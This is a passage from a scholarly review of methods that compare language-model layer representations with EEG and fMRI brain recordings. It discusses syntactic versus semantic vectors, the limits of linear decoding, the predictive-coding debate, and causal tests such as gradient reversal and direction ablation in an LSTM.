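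They checked how well the vectors separated grammar from meaning by decoding grammatical and semantic categories from them. Models trained on labels scored above 95% on grammar and about 25% on meaning, where guessing gave 16%. Models trained on content words scored above 80% on meaning but still reached 45% on grammar. This is unsurprising, because knowing that a word is *house* makes it easy to guess that it is a noun. The syntactic vectors therefore contain almost no information about word meaning, while the semantic vectors still contain a fair amount about grammar.

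Both kinds of vector predicted fMRI responses in much the same wide network on both sides of the brain, in 51 people listening to *The Little Prince*. The regions where each did best differed more. The researchers took the best-predicted tenth of the brain for each kind and measured the overlap, as the share of points in either set that were in both:

| Model | Left hemisphere | Right hemisphere |
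|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.14 | 0.52 |
| GPT-2 | 0.20 | 0.60 |

The left hemisphere separates syntactic and semantic information better than the right, but neither separates them completely. GPT-2 trained on the full text also predicted activity in most regions better than the syntactic and semantic vectors did together. Some of what the brain shares with an ordinary language model therefore seems to arise when syntax and meaning combine, and no method that classifies information as either syntactic or semantic will place it correctly.

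This design would suit the Dutch study. A researcher could train a copy of the LSTM on grammatical labels and decode its layer vectors from the Sentence EEG. These vectors would replace the Jabberwocky vectors as the syntax-only target and avoid pseudo-words that might resemble real ones. The labels would still follow the fixed order of word classes in the Dutch items, so the problem of position would remain.

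A match could also come from the meanings of single words, or from information about which word is likely to come next. Merlin and Toneva (2022), in *Language models and brains align due to more than next-word prediction*, tried to subtract both, using three small GPT-2 models and fMRI from eight people reading the *Harry Potter* chapter. They first scrambled each 20-word stretch of input. Scrambling leaves the same words in place, so they attribute the loss in brain match, $\Delta$, to everything except single words:

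$$\Delta = \Delta_{\text{prediction}} + \Delta_{\text{other}}$$

To remove the prediction term, they trained each model further on part of the chapter and tested it on the rest. They stopped at the point where scrambling hurt the retrained model's next-word prediction about as much as it had hurt the original's. Subtracting one loss from the other then roughly cancels prediction:

$$\Delta^{\text{retrained}} - \Delta^{\text{original}} \approx \Delta^{\text{retrained}}_{\text{other}} - \Delta^{\text{original}}_{\text{other}}$$

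The remainder was positive in two language regions, the inferior frontal gyrus and the angular gyrus, for all three models. A simpler comparison supports the same conclusion. The retrained model predicted the next word better on scrambled text than the original model did on intact text, but it matched the brain less closely.

The evidence is suggestive at best. Merlin and Toneva say that statistical significance is hard to reach with eight such varied participants, and the remainder shrank as the models got larger. The cancellation also assumes that brain match rises linearly with next-word prediction. In their data the two correlated at 0.61, so a linear relationship explains only about 37% of the variation. Even if the remainder is real, it could be grammar, the meaning of phrases or both, because their design groups all information about word combinations together.

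### What a linear map hides

Suppose that the same underlying features $s$ (number, tense and so on) determine both the brain's response and the layer vector, but each mixes them in its own way:

$$x = As, \qquad y = Bs$$

If $A$ can be inverted, then $y = BA^{-1}x$, and a linear decoder can predict the layer vector perfectly whatever $A$ and $B$ are. The brain might signal number and tense at separate electrodes, while the network stores their sum in one entry and their difference in another. Number might also account for most of the variation in the network's vectors but hardly affect the EEG. The decoder's weights can compensate for all such differences. A high score therefore shows that the information is available in both the EEG and the layer, but it shows very little about whether they encode it in the same format.

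In *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) predicted fMRI responses to *The Little Prince* from each of the 12 layers of a multilingual transformer, mBERT, in 49 English, 35 Mandarin and 28 French listeners. The layers' vectors changed steadily with depth, so that distant layers resembled each other much less than neighbouring ones, but the brain scores hardly changed. For most pairs of layers, the difference in score was not significant in the great majority of 416 brain regions. Layers that arrange their information quite differently can thus fit the brain about equally well, presumably because each fit uses information that passes through all of them.

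A linear decoder can also miss information that is fully present. Let $a$ be 1 if a sentence's subject is plural and −1 if it is singular, and let $b$ do the same for its verb. The product $ab$ is then 1 when they agree, as in *mannen bouwen*, and −1 when they do not, as in *mannen bouwt*. If the EEG contained $a$ and $b$ perfectly, multiplying them would give the agreement. But if $a$ and $b$ are independent and equally often 1 and −1, the product has zero correlation with every weighted sum of $a$ and $b$. A linear decoder would therefore fail to predict a layer that stored only agreement from this EEG.

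Hashemzadeh and colleagues name three conditions for successful decoding: the EEG must contain a correlate of some aspect of language, the layer must contain one too, and the relation between them must be linear. A positive result means that all three hold. A null result is harder to interpret, because either at least one condition fails or all three hold and the signal is too weak to detect with 640 words. Any of these could explain the failure on word lists and LSTM3's failure on Jabberwocky.

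### Why one layer may be easier to predict

The same EEG information can produce different scores for two layers. Earlier sections raised this for word class, and a rough calculation shows how little it takes. Scale the true difference between two words' vectors to length 1, and let $q$ be the share of its squared length that comes from word class. Suppose that the decoder recovers exactly that part and nothing else, and that its errors in the direction of the true difference follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1. The pair then passes the 2 vs. 2 test with probability $\Phi(q)$, where $\Phi$ gives the area under the standard normal curve to the left of $q$:

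| Share of the difference due to word class | 2 vs. 2 accuracy |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.540 |
| 20% | 0.579 |
| 25% | 0.599 |

LSTM1 and LSTM2 scored 0.581 and 0.600 on normal sentences. Under these assumptions, that gap would appear even if LSTM2 held no more information about meaning than LSTM1, as long as word class accounted for a quarter of the differences between LSTM2's vectors and a fifth of those between LSTM1's.

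A layer may also match the brain well because it contains many kinds of information. Antonello and Huth (2024), in *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?*, question a popular explanation that language models fit brain data because both predict the next word. They used each of 97 sets of vectors, taken from word embeddings, language models, translation models and grammatical taggers, to predict fMRI from five people who had listened to about five hours of podcasts. How well a set of vectors predicted the next word correlated at 0.847 with how well it predicted the fMRI data, as expected under that explanation.

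To measure how general each set of vectors was, they compressed the information it shares with static word vectors into 20 numbers and tested how well those numbers predicted the other 96 sets. This score correlated with brain match at 0.864. They also scored how well each set predicted the inner vectors of a network that translates English into German, and that score correlated with brain match at 0.780. None of the listeners spoke fluent German, so the second correlation doesn't suggest that the brain understands English by translating it. The simpler explanation is that vectors rich in many kinds of linguistic information do well on all three measures.

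LSTM2 fits that description. In the probing experiment it beat LSTM1 on nine of the ten tasks, both syntactic and semantic. Its lead on the EEG could reflect general richness, but the argument only partly applies here. Antonello and Huth predicted the brain from the vectors, so extra information in a vector does no harm if the penalty is well chosen. The Dutch decoder predicts the vectors from the EEG, so any information that the EEG lacks makes a vector harder to predict. A rich layer therefore has an advantage only if its extra information also appears in the EEG. Scoring the Dutch layers by how well they predict vectors from other Dutch models would show whether they rank the same on generality as on EEG decoding.

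### Shared computation or shared statistics

Some researchers read the match between brains and language models as a sign that both work in a similar way. Caucheteux, Gramfort and King (2023), in *Evidence of a predictive coding hierarchy in the human brain*, confirmed in 304 people listening to short stories that the activations of language models map linearly onto brain responses. They propose that the brain continuously predicts what is coming at several timescales, while language models mostly predict nearby words. If so, a model should fit the brain better when it also has information about words further ahead. Other evidence is that deeper layers match later brain activity in the MEG and implanted-electrode studies. Untrained networks do not show this order, so it depends on something the models learn.

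Others think that brains and models simply pick up the same regularities in language. The strongest evidence that the brain predicts upcoming words was that its activity before a word begins already correlates with that word's vector. Antonello (2026), in *Does the brain really know what word is coming next?*, a commentary on experiments by Schönmann and colleagues, explains that this correlation may arise from the statistics of language, because words depend on their neighbours. In the Dutch sentences, for instance, a noun always follows an adjective such as *lieve*. Even if the brain responded only to the adjective, a decoder could predict from the EEG that a noun's vector comes next. This is the three-link chain again, with the dependence between neighbouring words as the middle link.

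Antonello and Huth also tested for prediction in the brain by comparing the layers of one model, GPT-2 Small. Its last layer is the best at predicting the next word, so if some part of the brain represents such predictions, that layer should explain something there that no earlier layer does. But it explained nothing anywhere in the cortex that the ninth of the 12 layers didn't. They conclude that the good fit of language models is not evidence for prediction in the brain, though they don't consider this result evidence against it either, because fMRI may be too slow or too coarse to detect it.

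Yang and colleagues' study adds to the doubts about shared computation. They did not find that early layers fit sensory regions best and late layers fit higher regions best, as should happen in every language if a transformer's layers corresponded to stages of processing in the brain. In some regions, one layer consistently fit best among the listeners of one language, but a region's consistency in one language was almost unrelated to its consistency in another (correlations of 0.001 to 0.022). The brain scores followed neither how well each layer predicts words nor the number of independent directions in which its vectors effectively vary. Static word vectors did at least as well as mBERT's last layer in all three languages, although in 46 of the 416 regions the last layer explained something that the model's own input vectors could not.

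This result does not refute the timing studies. Yang and colleagues gave the model only the current sentence, about 15 words on average, whereas in Raugel and colleagues' MEG data much of the link between depth and timing appeared only as the context grew towards 50 words. fMRI is also slow, and the correlations were very low, averaging below 0.04 even in the best-fitting brain networks, so small differences between layers are easy to miss.

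Shared statistics probably explain most of the average match, since static vectors achieve much of it. The order in which the matches appear over time is harder to explain this way and is the best evidence for shared computation. But two systems can both process simple information before complex information and do completely different things at each step.

The Dutch study can reach its main goal without settling this dispute. If the decoder succeeds because the listeners' brains and the LSTM have both absorbed the regularities of Dutch grammar, the result still shows which layer carries those regularities. For a layer to carry syntax, the property it shares with the brain must be syntax, but the brain and the network don't have to compute it in the same way.

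### Does the network use what the brain shares?

A network may carry information that has no effect on its output, so a researcher has to change the network to find out whether the information matters. In *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, Merlin and Toneva (2026) trained models to match brain activity poorly and measured what else the models lost. They started from BERT, GPT-2 and a one-billion-parameter Llama model, and used fMRI from people reading *Harry Potter* or stories from a radio show.

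Each model received an extra output layer that learned to predict the fMRI from the model's vectors. Training normally adjusts a model to help its output layers. Here a step called gradient reversal flipped the sign of the adjustment, so the output layer kept trying to predict the brain while the model kept changing its vectors to prevent it. The model also went on learning to predict words from the same text. The two goals together gave the quantity that training minimised:

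$$\mathcal{L} = 0.1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{language}} + 10\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{brain}}$$

A control model went through the same training with the fMRI images in shuffled order, which caused the same kind of interference without removing any real link to the brain. The researchers kept only the pairs of models whose brain match differed significantly but whose word prediction did not. They then ran more than 200 probing tasks on both models in each pair and counted how often one significantly beat the other.

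Averaged over all models and datasets, the control won significantly more often, which the researchers take as evidence that brain alignment is necessary for linguistic competence. BERT and Llama each showed the effect, but GPT-2 just missed significance on *Harry Potter* (p = 0.055) and gave inconsistent results on the radio stories, where the training had removed less of the match. The losses looked largest for syntax and semantics, but the averaged differences for individual areas were not significant.

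The experiment shows more than a correlation. Making a model worse at predicting the brain made its vectors less informative about language, and the shuffled control makes it unlikely that the training procedure alone caused this. But gradient reversal removes whatever information helps to predict fMRI, including ordinary facts about words and grammar. A model without those facts would do worse on linguistic probes whether or not resemblance to a brain matters in itself.

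The result is also weak evidence that models use this information. By design, the misaligned models still predicted words about as well as the controls, so whatever information they lost was of little use for word prediction, at least on these stories. The 200 tasks are also probes, which test what the vectors contain, not what the model does with it.

The researchers also trained models towards the brain recordings. These models beat the shuffled control in every setting, but they beat the original model in most but not all settings. Part of their advantage over the control may therefore come from the control having become worse than the original model.

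For a small LSTM, a more targeted test is possible. Let $v$ be a direction of length 1 in LSTM2's vectors that the EEG decoder predicts well. The researcher removes it at every word,

$$h' = h - (h \cdot v)\,v$$

and lets the network continue from $h'$. If the direction carries the number of the subject and the network uses it, then after *mannen* the probability of *bouwen* should fall relative to *bouwt*. Removing random directions with the same variance would show how much any damage of that size costs. Nobody has reported this test for the Dutch network.

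### What EEG adds to probing

Probing is cheaper than recording EEG from 27 people, and it can identify the property it finds, which an EEG decoder cannot. But a decoder trained on EEG offers someone studying the model two things that a probe does not.

One advantage of comparing layers with EEG, rather than probing them, is that the researcher does not have to choose the labels. A probe for tense can only find tense, or something that varies with it. The EEG reflects distinctions that the listeners' brains make, including graded ones for which linguists have no label. Much of the information in a layer vector is probably irrelevant to human language, and the EEG picks out a part that people also respond to. If the decoder succeeds on a layer where every probe fails, the layer contains something that the probes did not cover.

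The decoder's accuracy depends on how prominent a property is in the layer vector. A probe takes that vector as input and can search it for a single useful direction, so a linear probe may perfectly read a property that takes up only 0.1% of the differences between vectors. The decoder has to predict the vector itself. In the calculation above, a property with a 0.1% share would raise the 2 vs. 2 accuracy from 0.5 to 0.5004. The decoder can therefore succeed only on information that shapes the vector as a whole. This may be part of the reason an English probe did far better than guessing on the Conv vectors, while the EEG decoder never beat chance on them in Dutch.

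The two methods can also be combined. A researcher could train a linear probe on LSTM2 to tell whether a noun names a person (*mannen*) or an animal (*honden*), then compute the probe's output for every subject noun in the Dutch items. This gives one number per word instead of a whole vector. The ridge decoder would then predict that number from the EEG, with whole sentences held out and shuffling only among nouns in the same position. A score above chance would link this property to both a direction in the layer and the listeners' responses. Repeating the test for LSTM1 and LSTM3 would compare the layers on this property alone, so a layer could not score higher just because its vectors were richer or easier to predict overall.
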